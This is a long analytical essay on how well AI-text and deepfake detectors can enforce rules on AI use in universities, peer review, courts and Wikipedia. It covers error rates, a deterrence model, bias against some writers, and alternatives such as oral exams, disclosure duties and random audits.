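These figures are all for text, so an editor checking a suspicious video shouldn't rely on them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found that deepfake detectors do far worse on real cases than on benchmarks. One likely reason is that benchmarks often contain clean files from known generators, while a clip that reaches a newspaper may come from a newer tool and may have lost quality through repeated compression, cropping or re-recording.

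### Reviews that AI has only polished

Several conferences and journals let reviewers use AI to improve their English but not to write the review. Saha and colleagues tested whether anyone could enforce such a rule. They began with 3,499 reviews that people had written for conferences between 2013 and 2017, before chatbots existed, and had language models produce other versions for the same papers:

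- For some, the model wrote the review from the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with extra advice on reviewing.
- For others, it received a list of the human reviewer's main points and expanded them to about four times the length.
- For the rest, it polished the human review for grammar, flow and clarity, with instructions to keep the structure and technical content. Saha and colleagues discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original.

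These rules allow only polishing. The table shows how often detectors labeled each kind of review "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used a wider range of prompts and newer models such as GPT-5. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of three open-source detectors.

| Detector | AI wrote the review | AI expanded human points | AI polished a human review | A person wrote it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
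| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Pangram made no mistakes on unaided human reviews, though it may have trained on some of them, since they were public. Its errors were on reviews that people had polished with AI, as the rule allowed. The error rate on these reviews ranged from 0.5% when the polishing model was GPT-5 to 5.5% when it was Qwen, an open-weight model.

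Saha and colleagues conclude that a conference can't currently enforce a polishing-only rule. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the conference does with flagged reviews. Suppose it receives 75,000 reviews, of which 30% are human reviews that AI polished and 20% are AI-written. Pangram would flag about 14,550 of the AI-written reviews and 700 of the polished ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. That is accurate enough to decide which reviews a senior researcher should reread, but not to punish people automatically, because 700 reviewers who had followed the rules would be punished too. If only 1% of the reviews were AI-written, barely half the flags would be right.

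The conference could forbid AI altogether and treat Pangram's "mixed" label as a violation too. Pangram would still have flagged none of the reviews written without AI, but it labeled 74.7% of the AI-polished reviews as human, so most people who used AI to polish their reviews would go undetected.

Saha and colleagues also tried to build a better detector for peer review. One method, which compared each review with 45 that AI had written about the same paper, still misclassified at least 4% of the polished reviews. A classifier trained on their own data flagged only 1.4% of polished reviews and caught nearly all the AI-written ones. But a conference can't know in advance which models its reviewers will use, and when the researchers left Qwen's reviews out of the training data and then tested the classifier on them, it flagged 11.5% of the polished ones.

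Reviewers can also break the rule without meaning to. When a polishing request included the paper or a generous word limit, the models sometimes added new content, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI. A reviewer worried about being flagged could make it more likely by running a polished review through the disguising tool. GPTZero flagged 3% of polished reviews before disguise and 65.6% afterwards.

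Pangram gave the label "AI" to over 90% of reviews that a model had expanded from a person's own points, so some of the 21% of ICLR reviews that it estimated were written by AI probably contained human judgements in a machine's words. These results are less relevant to the papers NeurIPS rejected. A typical review fits into one of Pangram's windows, while a paper fills many, and a polished paper is unlikely to have most of its windows flagged by chance. That could still happen if an author's style causes false flags throughout the paper.

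Pangram flagged 3.1% of polished reviews but 64–80% of rewritten abstracts, although both studies were about people who use AI to improve their own writing. The researchers' instructions to the model probably explain most of the difference. Saha and colleagues told it to preserve the content and structure. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* asked it to make at least some changes and to make the prose better and more human-sounding. A student told that she may use AI "to improve her writing" could reasonably ask for either kind of edit.

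### Texts with more than one author

Schnell's own paper shows how hard it can be to decide what a detector should flag. He asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty. The model linked the question to statistical theory, suggested structures and titles, and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the argument, corrected errors in the mathematics, rewrote most of the sections, and took responsibility for the result. The paper is AI-written if a model only has to have written part of the first draft, but probably not if a model has to have written most of the final words.

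A detector learns one of these definitions from its training examples, and an institution may be using another. Schnell separates four claims that people treat as one when they accuse a student: that the text resembles AI output, that a model produced it, that the student used the model, and that this use broke the rule. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and a detector can help only with the first two.

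Watermarks have the same problem, since Claude also marks text that it has only edited. EU law exempts standard editing help from the marking duty, and Stan points out that the Commission's example is grammar correction. Such light corrections may leave too little of a mark to detect. A detector is most likely to find Claude's mark on human work when Claude edited the text extensively but the ideas and argument were still the writer's.

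### Judging the evidence against the rule

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that detectors test whether a person followed the rule, rather than whether AI wrote the text. The enforcer would start from the rule and compare two hypotheses, that the person worked in a way it permits and that she worked in a way it prohibits. The result for identical texts can then depend on the rule. ICLR requires authors to declare routine language editing and NeurIPS doesn't, so the same paper with undeclared edits would comply at NeurIPS but break the rules at ICLR.

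A report under the scheme might give a 38% probability that a model drafted a review in breach of the rule, with a warning that the estimate is less reliable for reviews under 300 words. The finding could also be that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

The proposal also changes how testers count errors. If a rule allows AI only for polishing, flagging a polished review is a false positive, and Pangram's rate of such errors is 3.1%. Under a total ban, polished reviews are violations, and Pangram misses most of them. A false positive rate measured only on unaided human writing therefore applies to the total ban but not to the polishing-only rule, which also requires a rate for polished reviews.

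Stating the question better doesn't add information, though. If a permitted and a prohibited way of working lead to the same text, the total variation distance (TV) between their outputs is zero, and no detector that sees only the text can separate them. The disclosures and tool logs that Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would also collect can help, but they are more useful for clearing people who followed the rule than for catching people who broke it. A reviewer who polished her draft in the conference's own tool can show the log, while someone who wants to break the rule will use a different chatbot and leave no log in that tool.

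### Tests that would settle the question

The evidence so far comes mostly from single experiments, each with its own models, texts and thresholds. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the classifiers that scored best on familiar data had often learned quirks of that data, and it calls for repeated testing against newly released models. For such testing, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want benchmarks to be procedures for producing test texts instead of fixed collections. Testers could then run the same human drafts through each new model in permitted and prohibited ways, and measure the detection rate at a false positive rate chosen in advance.

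Independent testers could distinguish an outdated detector from merging classes by testing detectors twice for every major model, first as they stood on the day of the model's release and again after retraining on its text. If retraining restored the detection rate each time, the classes would still be distinguishable, and vendors would only have to keep retraining. If freshly trained detectors caught less with every release at the same false positive rate, the total variation distance (TV) between the classes would probably be shrinking, and better detectors would eventually stop helping.

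The testers would need separate results for unaltered, edited and disguised text, and for images, audio and video. They would also need recent samples that people wrote under supervision, since older documents can't show whether people now write more like chatbots. If a rule allows AI only for polishing, they would have to measure how often the detector wrongly flags text that a person wrote and AI polished.

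## What happens to compliance as the chance of being caught falls

A worse detector catches fewer people, and more people may also break the rule, because some obey only while breaking it looks too risky. The economist Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), assumes that a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from any other use of her time. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

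Later economists added mistakes by the enforcer. According to *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012), Png published a version in 1986 that counts both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions, and Polinsky and Shavell, among others, adopted it.

### When a rule deters

As before, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Let *c* be the chance that a flag leads to punishment, and *F* the size of the penalty. Someone who breaks the rule expects to lose *cFd*, and someone who obeys it expects to lose *cFf*. The rule deters a person only if the difference is larger than *g*, her gain from breaking it:

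*c* × *F* × (*d* − *f*) > *g*.

False positives weaken deterrence because a student who may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating.

For example, a student might value a chatbot-written essay at 20 and lose 100 if her university punished her, with half of all flags leading to punishment. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, cheating raises her expected loss by 44.5, which is more than the 20 she gains, so the rule deters her. If the detection rate falls to 20%, cheating raises her expected loss by only 9.5, and she cheats. The university could respond with a harsher penalty, but honest students who are falsely flagged would risk that penalty too.

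| Detection rate | Left side at a penalty of 100 | Penalty that would deter her | Honest student's expected loss at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44.5 | 100 is more than enough | 0.5 (at 100) |
| 20% | 9.5 | about 211 | about 1 |
| 5% | 2 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 0 | No penalty is enough | – |

If the university sets the penalty just high enough to deter cheating, an honest student loses *gf*/(*d* − *f*) on average, whatever the value of *c*. At a 2% detection rate, that loss is as large as the gain from cheating. No detector can make *d* − *f* larger than the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, so if AI and human writing converged, the university would need ever harsher penalties to deter cheating, even with the best detector.

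### Why harsher penalties are a poor substitute

A university can't go beyond expulsion, so it may have no penalty as large as 1,000. Panels may also want stronger proof before they impose a severe penalty. If doubling the penalty halves the chance that a flag leads to punishment, the expected penalty stays the same. Becker adds that people with judicial experience generally think offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity.

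The university could lower the detector's threshold instead. Suppose this raises the detection rate from 20% to 60% and the false positive rate from 1% to 10%. The original penalty of 100 would then deter the student, since the left side is 25, but an honest student's expected loss would be 5. That is the same loss as with a penalty of 1,000 and a 5% detection rate, but the university would punish many more honest students, each less severely. Kaplow (2012) analyses this kind of choice in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*. In his models, the prospect of a mistaken penalty also discourages harmless behaviour, so the enforcer has to weigh deterrence against that loss.

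Careful hearings protect honest students but do little to deter cheating. If a panel punished half of the flagged cheats but only a tenth of the flagged honest students, an honest student's expected loss at the original penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. At a 20% detection rate, the extra loss a student expects from cheating would rise only from 9.5 to 9.9, because the panel never sees the other 80% of cheats.

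### A test with real money

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the model on 192 students in Milan. Each student started with €10 and chose whether to take another €10 from a randomly matched partner. The fine was also €10, and the researchers varied how often thieves escaped it and how often honest players had to pay it. The first 48 students played several versions:

| Thieves who escaped the fine | Honest players fined | Students who stole |
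|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% |
| 50% | None | 81% |
| None | 50% | 87% |

In a second study, the other 144 students made one choice each. When half of thieves escaped, 75% of students stole, and when half of honest players paid the fine, 92% stole. Stealing gained €5 on average in both versions, so the simple formula predicts no difference. But stealing was the safe choice in the second version, because a thief was sure to end up with €10, while an honest player had an even chance of losing everything. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to equalise this effect, the difference disappeared. A student who fears a large loss may therefore respond to false positives more strongly than the formula suggests.

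The students knew the exact error rates, which were far higher than those of a good AI detector, and played for small sums. The experiment supports the direction of the effect the model predicts better than it supports any of the model's numbers.

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questions whether false positives affect deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca summarise a later version of his argument, in which they have no effect when the authorities punish the wrong person for a crime that somebody did commit. Behaving well does little to reduce that risk, since a thief may also be blamed for someone else's theft. This fits an AI customer whose account a criminal has stolen. But when an essay is falsely flagged, usually no offence has taken place. A student who submits a chatbot's essay instead of her own avoids the risk that the detector will misjudge her writing,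 so the original model fits essays better.

### Who gets caught

With the example's penalty and gain, the rule deters a student only if the detector would catch her more than 41% of the time. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* also warns that this chance depends on her skill and budget. If she disguises her text, the rule is just enough to deter her if Pangram catches 45% of such texts, as it did with peer reviews, but hardly affects her if it catches under 4%, as it did with abstracts.

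Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt (2026) ran 160 long papers through Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram. *A flag is not a verdict* (2026), a workplace training module that summarises the study, reports that a disguising prompt cut one tool's detection rate to 22.5% and another's to 2.5%. Detection also depended on which AI tool wrote the paper. OpenAI's Deep Research, then its most advanced writing tool, produced 40 complete papers, and none scored above Turnitin's "uncertain" range. Turnitin rated papers about half written by the ordinary GPT-4o at 34% AI on average. A student who had Deep Research write the whole paper would therefore have looked more honest than one who used GPT-4o for half of it. Pangram rated the Deep Research papers 86% AI on average, so this advantage depended on which detector the university chose.

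Skill affects the chance of being caught, even without special tools. Epoch AI found that detectors missed imitations of a particular author's style most often in scientific writing. A graduate student could ask a model to imitate her old papers, while a first-year student who pastes in the assignment question gets the model's recognisable default style.

An AI company's usual penalty is a ban. If a banned user can open another account in minutes, *F* is close to zero and even a 99% detection rate won't deter him. Identity checks raise *F*, because he then needs a new identity as well as a new account.

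### More violations with no more flags

Violations may spread as more people learn that a rule is easy to break. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites HEPI surveys in which the share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into their work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Do runs an education technology company, but the surveys are HEPI's. The increase doesn't show that students thought detectors had weakened, because the models also improved and some universities began to allow more AI use.

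A university might not notice such an increase from its detector's results. The table applies the survey's percentages to 10,000 essays under a ban on AI, with a 1% false positive rate and invented detection rates.

| AI-written essays | Detection rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Chance that a flag is right | AI essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 270 | 97 | 74% | 30 |
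| 12% | 20% | 240 | 88 | 73% | 960 |
| 30% | 20% | 600 | 70 | 90% | 2,400 |

Between the first two rows, the number of flags falls slightly and their accuracy hardly changes, but the university misses 32 times as many AI-written essays. In the third row, the flags are more accurate than before, so a panel that looked only at flagged essays might conclude the system was working better. To find out how many AI-written essays it missed, the university would need an anonymous survey or a comparison with supervised work.

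The gain from cheating can also rise as more students cheat. If teachers grade students against each other, or raise their expectations because so many essays are fluent, an honest student falls behind. Her gain from cheating might rise from 20 to 30, and it would then take a higher detection rate to deter her.

### Whom the false positives fall on

A detector with a low average error rate can still make more errors for some groups than others. In a 2023 test, detectors wrongly flagged 61% of essays by non-native English writers (Liang et al., *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*). Do explains that people writing carefully in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their wording more predictable.

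If a detector caught 90% of AI essays and wrongly flagged 61% of these students' own work, the left side of the formula would be 14.5. The rule would not deter them, because writing their own essays would lower their expected penalty by less than the 20 that cheating is worth. An honest student in this group would also expect to lose 30.5 from false flags, which is more than the value of cheating.

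Newer evidence on long papers is much more reassuring. The human-written papers in Van Vlasselaer and colleagues' study were 40 theses that non-native graduate students had written before 2019. Three of the four tools gave no false positives, and the fourth, GPTZero, rated none of the theses more than 5% AI. With so few theses, a tool that made no errors in this sample could still have a false positive rate of up to about 7.5%. Length may explain some of the difference from the 2023 result. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, testing its own product, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. It also describes anecdotal evidence that detectors and human readers mistake autistic people's writing for AI, which is a reason to test for this error but doesn't establish how often it happens.

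In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on papers from an academic editing service. Non-native speakers wrote the papers, and human editors then improved the English. The table shows results for papers from 2018 to 2022.

| Detector | Original papers flagged | Edited papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
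| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

MAGE would therefore have been less likely to flag an author who paid for a human editor, and Fast-DetectGPT would have been more likely to. Park and colleagues used each detector's standard settings, so the 100% rate may reflect a badly chosen threshold. They had no papers by native speakers for comparison and tested no commercial detectors. Their results show that an honest author's risk of being flagged depends on the detector, but they don't show that the best detectors treat non-native speakers unfairly.

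Better engineering may not be able to remove every such gap. A small group of students might write essays so similar to AI output that the total variation distance between the two is only 0.3. A detector that catches 90% of AI essays must then flag at least 60% of this group's honest ones. If the group makes up 1% of students and the detector flags 0.4% of everyone else's honest work, the detector's average false positive rate is still about 1%. The university usually can't adjust for this, because it doesn't know how each student writes. A sample of each student's supervised writing would help, although a student's style may change later.

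This argument proves what would happen if such a group existed, but only testing can show whether one exists. The 40 theses suggest that non-native graduate students as a whole are not such a group when they write long papers.

Complaints are another, rougher indication. HEPI reports that three of the four AI cases the student ombudsman published involved international or second-language students, though students who could lose a visa may be more likely to complain.

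### Precautions and uneven enforcement

Some honest students already take precautions. Edcafe AI's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?*, a blog post from a company that sells teaching software, describes a student who ran her own writing through AI to check whether it would look suspicious. The post also says that HEPI's 2026 survey found students clearly anxious about false accusations. A vendor's anecdote is weak evidence, and neither source measures how many students change what they write.

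In the model, an honest student's expected loss at the original penalty is 0.5, so she has little reason to take precautions such as recording every draft. If the university raises the penalty to 1,000, she would accept up to 5 in lost time and worse writing to remove the risk. Some precautions can also backfire, as the disguising tool did when GPTZero checked polished peer reviews.

Staff change their behaviour too. In Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, a lecturer at Villa College in the Maldives describes regularly reporting suspected cheats to the misconduct office. After the lecturer was falsely accused of using AI in their own research, they found it harder to keep accusing others. If one tutor refers every flag and another refers none, a flagged student's average chance of referral is 50%, but the second tutor's students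 face no threat. Students may learn which tutor is which, and the first tutor's students have reason to feel unfairly treated.

The University of Kentucky (2026) advises that detectors become more or less effective as AI tools change, often within a semester. Two students who cheat in the same way, one in September and one in December, may therefore face different odds of being caught, and neither can know what those odds are.

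Rizzolli and Stanca cite an argument by Ehrlich that wrongful convictions can strengthen deterrence if other people believe the convicted person was guilty. A student who hears that her university expelled someone may think its detector is better than it is. But once an accusation is widely known to be false, cheats can cite it in their defence, and panels may start to dismiss accurate flags.

### People who obey anyway

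The theft game also shows that some people obey without a financial reason. In every version with errors, a thief could never end up with less money than an honest player, and might end up with more. Yet in the second study, between 6% and 25% of students refused to steal, depending on the version. Risk aversion can't explain these refusals, though a few students may have misunderstood the game.

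Taking money from another person is more obviously wrong than asking a chatbot for a paragraph, so the lab result may overstate how many people would obey an unenforced AI rule. But it could also understate it, because the students in the lab had no teacher to respect and no degree to be proud of. In HEPI's survey, which is closer to the real situation, 94% of undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% admitted putting its text straight into their submissions. Some of the others may have lied, feared detection or disliked the chatbot's prose, but many probably thought that pasting it in would be wrong.

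Threats can weaken this motive. Rizzolli and Stanca describe an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair in which people stole less under a small threat of punishment than under a larger one, although a severe threat did reduce theft. The researchers concluded that threats may crowd out people's own wish to obey. A university that drops a weak detector but keeps explaining its rule may therefore lose less compliance than Becker's model predicts.

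Students and staff would still know from the rule what the university considers honest work. But the rule would mainly burden the people who agree with it, who would spend a weekend on an essay while their classmates generated theirs with AI in a minute.

### When real recordings can be dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can make other rules harder to enforce. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) called one such effect the *liar's dividend*. As people learn that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. A politician considering a bribe then has less to fear from a hidden camera, because a genuine recording is less likely to lead to punishment. So *c* has fallen for bribery, even if nobody has broken a deepfake law.

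CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) gives an example of how much can depend on whether a recording is real. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. President Trump suggested the missile might have been another country's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. His estimate covers all kinds of content, so it can't be used as the chance that a particular war video is fake, but viewers who believe it will find any denial more plausible.

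Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real politicians' scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician called the story false. The denial raised support for the politician when people had only read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video.

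Those experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, when viewers had better reason to trust what they saw. Repeating them with today's viewers would show whether video still gives the same protection against false denials. If it doesn't, a false denial could work as well against a recording as it did against a written report. Voters can accept a denial without evidence, but such a denial may still achieve little in court, since the Iowa Supreme Court admitted a disputed video when the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated it.

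## Whether the rules that avoid detectors hold up

When a detector catches too few people to deter the rest, an institution can try a rule that doesn't need one. Before it can act, someone still has to establish a fact, such as what a student can do unaided or whether a cited court case exists.

| Substitute | Fact to establish | Who has the evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
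| Supervised or oral exam | What the student can do unaided | The examiner | Staff time, stress | Hidden help; long projects don't fit |
| Writing-process record | How the text came about | The writer and a software company | Privacy | The writer types out AI text by hand |
| Disclosure duty | Whether people declared their AI use | The writer | A few minutes per form | People don't declare it |
| Identity check | Who is asking | The applicant and the provider | Delay, honest people turned away | Borrowed identities; real names with bad intentions |
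| Cap on volume | How much one person has sent in | The organiser | Limits on productive honest people | Extra names or accounts |
| Rule on a visible fault | Whether the fault is there | Anyone who checks | Checking time | Many harms leave no fault |
| Random audit | What happened in the cases drawn | The auditor | Many hours on a few cases | The audit is too rare, or can't find the truth |

### Staff time and marking

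Oral exams with human examiners take a lot of staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an introductory computing course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute exams. That took about 180 hours, or 17 minutes per student for 10 minutes of conversation.

Sarne and colleagues used an AI system instead of human examiners. The 247 students on their operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel could use AI to write their programs. After handing in each program, the student sat in an unattended, recorded room and typed answers to three questions about particular lines of the code. The university held 546 of these 16-minute exams, and the model cost an average of at most $1.37 per exam. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours to hold them all.

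The exam scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the same student's program (−0.07) but did correlate with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). The exam apparently measured something that the programs didn't show. Part of that may have been how well students write. Sarne and colleagues haven't yet compared the system's marks with a human examiner's.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken exams that 73 students at New York University took at home. At full voice prices, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Three language models marked each transcript separately, then revised their marks after reading each other's reasons. In the first term, all three agreed exactly on 29% of marks before this exchange and 74% after it. In the second term, they agreed on 49% before and 86% after. The final marks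 were more consistent, but they could still be wrong, since one model may simply have adopted another's mark.

### Stress, disability and hidden help

In the first New York group, 83% of students who answered a survey found the exam more stressful than a written one. The figure was 63% in the second group, after the researchers gave the AI examiner a gentler voice and made it ask fewer questions at once. Unfamiliarity may partly explain the stress, since *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites courses with human examiners in which stress fell after the first oral exam. But all nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before also found this one more stressful.

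A live exam favours students who can put an answer into words quickly. Someone who stutters, or who is thinking in a second language, can know the material and still do badly. Ansari (2026) argues in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* that a university that replaces detectors with oral exams stops falsely flagging non-native writers, but may introduce new biases in how it marks speech. Some students with anxiety found the AI examiner easier than other exams, so no single format suits everyone. Adjustments also take time. The teachers in *The Conversational Exam* (2026) had to agree on a separate timer with each student entitled to extra time, and held several calls with the disability office.

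Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that they can't fully prevent a student at home from getting live answers from another AI, for example through an earpiece. Students had to film themselves, but one who repeated the answers fluently would look honest. Software that watches remote exams is itself a kind of detector. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about 70 computing teachers. Participants said that recordings with AI flags had given staff more to review, and that European data protection law rules out such recording in some places. Staff can take devices away in an exam hall, but distance students may live too far from one.

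### What an exam leaves out

An oral exam is a poor way to find out who wrote something. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their own code. Conversely, teachers at the workshop said some students do well in these exams by studying AI-written work closely, without the skill to have produced it. They recommended asking students to change or extend the code on the spot, which is harder to rehearse.

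Teachers at the workshop also thought conventional exams can't adequately assess extended design, collaboration or project work. A university can keep setting such work as practice, but students may learn little if AI does it for them. On one 700-student programming course with an open-ended project, failure rates in the in-person tests rose. The teacher thought students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't". Ansari cites stronger evidence from a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 school pupils, in which those with unguided access to AI did much better while practising and worse in an exam taken without it. A supervised exam can show that a student hasn't learned, but it may come too late to help her.

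### Records of how someone wrote

A university could instead ask students to record their writing process. Authorship, a tool from the writing software company Grammarly, marks text as student-written, AI-generated or copied and lets a teacher replay the writing of the whole assignment. It also tracks writing activity across browser tabs.

A student can defeat a typing record by generating an essay with AI and retyping it. As Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* points out, the record would then show that she spent a long time typing her paper, though the extra effort would probably put some students off.

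Software can also analyse the typing itself, since people plan and revise as they compose, which affects the timing of their keystrokes. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a simple classifier tested on 4,971 writers. If the scores of honest and dishonest typists followed two bell curves of equal width, such a classifier would catch only about 16% of the dishonest ones at a 1% false positive rate. Pangram does far better on unedited AI text.

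Other records have similar problems. One teacher at the workshop asked students to hand in their own evaluations of AI output, and the students had AI write those too. Recording may also change how people write. Watkins, in *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, imagines a writer who sticks to simple words so that nobody sees her struggle to spell the hard ones. A record a student chooses to keep is less intrusive and can support her account if someone accuses her. It isn't proof, though, because an AI agent can produce a convincing series of drafts.

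### Duties to disclose

Many publishers let authors use AI if they disclose it. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required authors to disclose AI use. The estimated amount of AI text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. They put the ratio of estimated use to disclosure at about 40 to 1 for early 2025.

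The real gap may be smaller, because He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgments, and Elsevier, a major publisher, asks authors for a separate declaration. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) also counted those declarations and found more disclosures. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, did the same. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that disclosure was far more common at the two computer science conferences it examined.

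| Papers | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|
| He and Bu's full-text sample, since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| One ophthalmology journal, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submitted papers | 64% |

These percentages don't measure compliance, because some of the other authors didn't use AI. Researchers surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi also consistently wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones didn't include this.

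Making disclosure compulsory doesn't ensure that people disclose, either. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use to the American Association for Cancer Research, even though it required them to. Ansari cites a British business school where 74% of students didn't complete the mandatory declaration on their coursework.

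Teachers at the workshop said that some students declare no AI use just to avoid writing out the details, and that others don't count an AI answer in their search results as AI use. Honesty can also count against an author. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers didn't mark papers down for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them marked papers down when the authors disclosed that AI had done all the work. Authors who used AI the most therefore have the strongest reason not to disclose it, and a publisher that wants to punish them for hiding it needs a detector.

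### Identity checks and limits on volume

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to come straight back, but they can't show what a user intends, so AI companies still monitor the security researchers they have vetted.

Enforcing a cap on volume requires counting, which doesn't get harder as AI text improves, but the organiser also has to know that one person isn't using several names. If an AI company limited each account to 100 requests a day, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies could still have sent 2.4 million requests a day. A cap like STOC's is harder to evade, because conference authors can't invent names so easily.

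### Punishing a fault that anyone can check

A judge can find that a case cited in a legal brief doesn't exist without knowing who wrote the brief. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about such invented cases, going back to Mata v. Avianca in June 2023, in which a lawyer had relied on ChatGPT. Vaquill, a legal technology vendor, reports that the database held 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026.

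Penalties can be heavy. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court ordering an attorney to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees, and ComplexDiscovery reports a total of $109,700 for one attorney in Oregon. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who cites a made-up case breaks that rule whether he or a chatbot invented it.

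The number of cases has kept rising all the same. From the same database, Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts the US decisions that involve a lawyer:

| Year | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The figures don't show that a larger share of briefs is faulty, because more lawyers may be using AI and more opponents may be checking citations. But penalties may not deter fake citations well. Becker's model assumes that people choose to break a rule, while a lawyer who trusts a chatbot may not realise he is breaking one. Checking citations is also a burden. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that fake citations distract from the merits of a case.

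Wikipedia's editors have adopted a similar approach. They usually discuss an article for a week before deleting it, but 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that administrators may now quickly delete certain AI-generated articles. An article qualifies if it contains a leftover chatbot phrase, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or cites papers that don't exist or are unrelated to the subject. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that such a phrase suggests the submitter didn't even proofread the text.

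Another of Wikipedia's rules depends more on detection, because editors have to be right about whether a person has a history of AI use. Once they have determined that someone does, the guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows them to undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. Others may restore the text after checking and revising it.

Many harms from AI use don't show up as errors in the text. A student can hand in an accurate AI-written essay and learn nothing from it. A peer reviewer can paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot and submit a sensible review. When someone asks an AI model for help with an attack, a correct answer does more damage than a faulty one.

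Better models will also make fewer visible mistakes. If chatbots stop inventing cases, courts will lose a clue to chatbot use, but they will also no longer have to deal with invented cases. Wikipedia would be worse off, because its editors also treat invented citations as a sign that nobody reviewed the article. An unreviewed article could contain other errors that are harder to spot.

### Random audits

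An institution can also pick a few cases at random and examine them thoroughly. One teacher at the workshop gives only some students an oral exam each week, so nobody knows in advance who will be chosen.

Suppose a course has 400 students, and the university interviews a random 5% of them about their essays for 20 minutes each. Of the students interviewed, 80% of those who had a chatbot write the essay fail, as do 2% of those who wrote their own, and the university penalizes everyone who fails. Cheating then raises a student's chance of a penalty by 5% × (80% − 2%), or 3.9 percentage points. In the earlier deterrence example, a student gained 20 by cheating and lost 100 if her university punished her. The table shows what it would take to deter her.

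| Students interviewed | Extra expected loss from cheating, at a penalty of 100 | Penalty that would deter her | Interview time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | about 513 | 7 hours |
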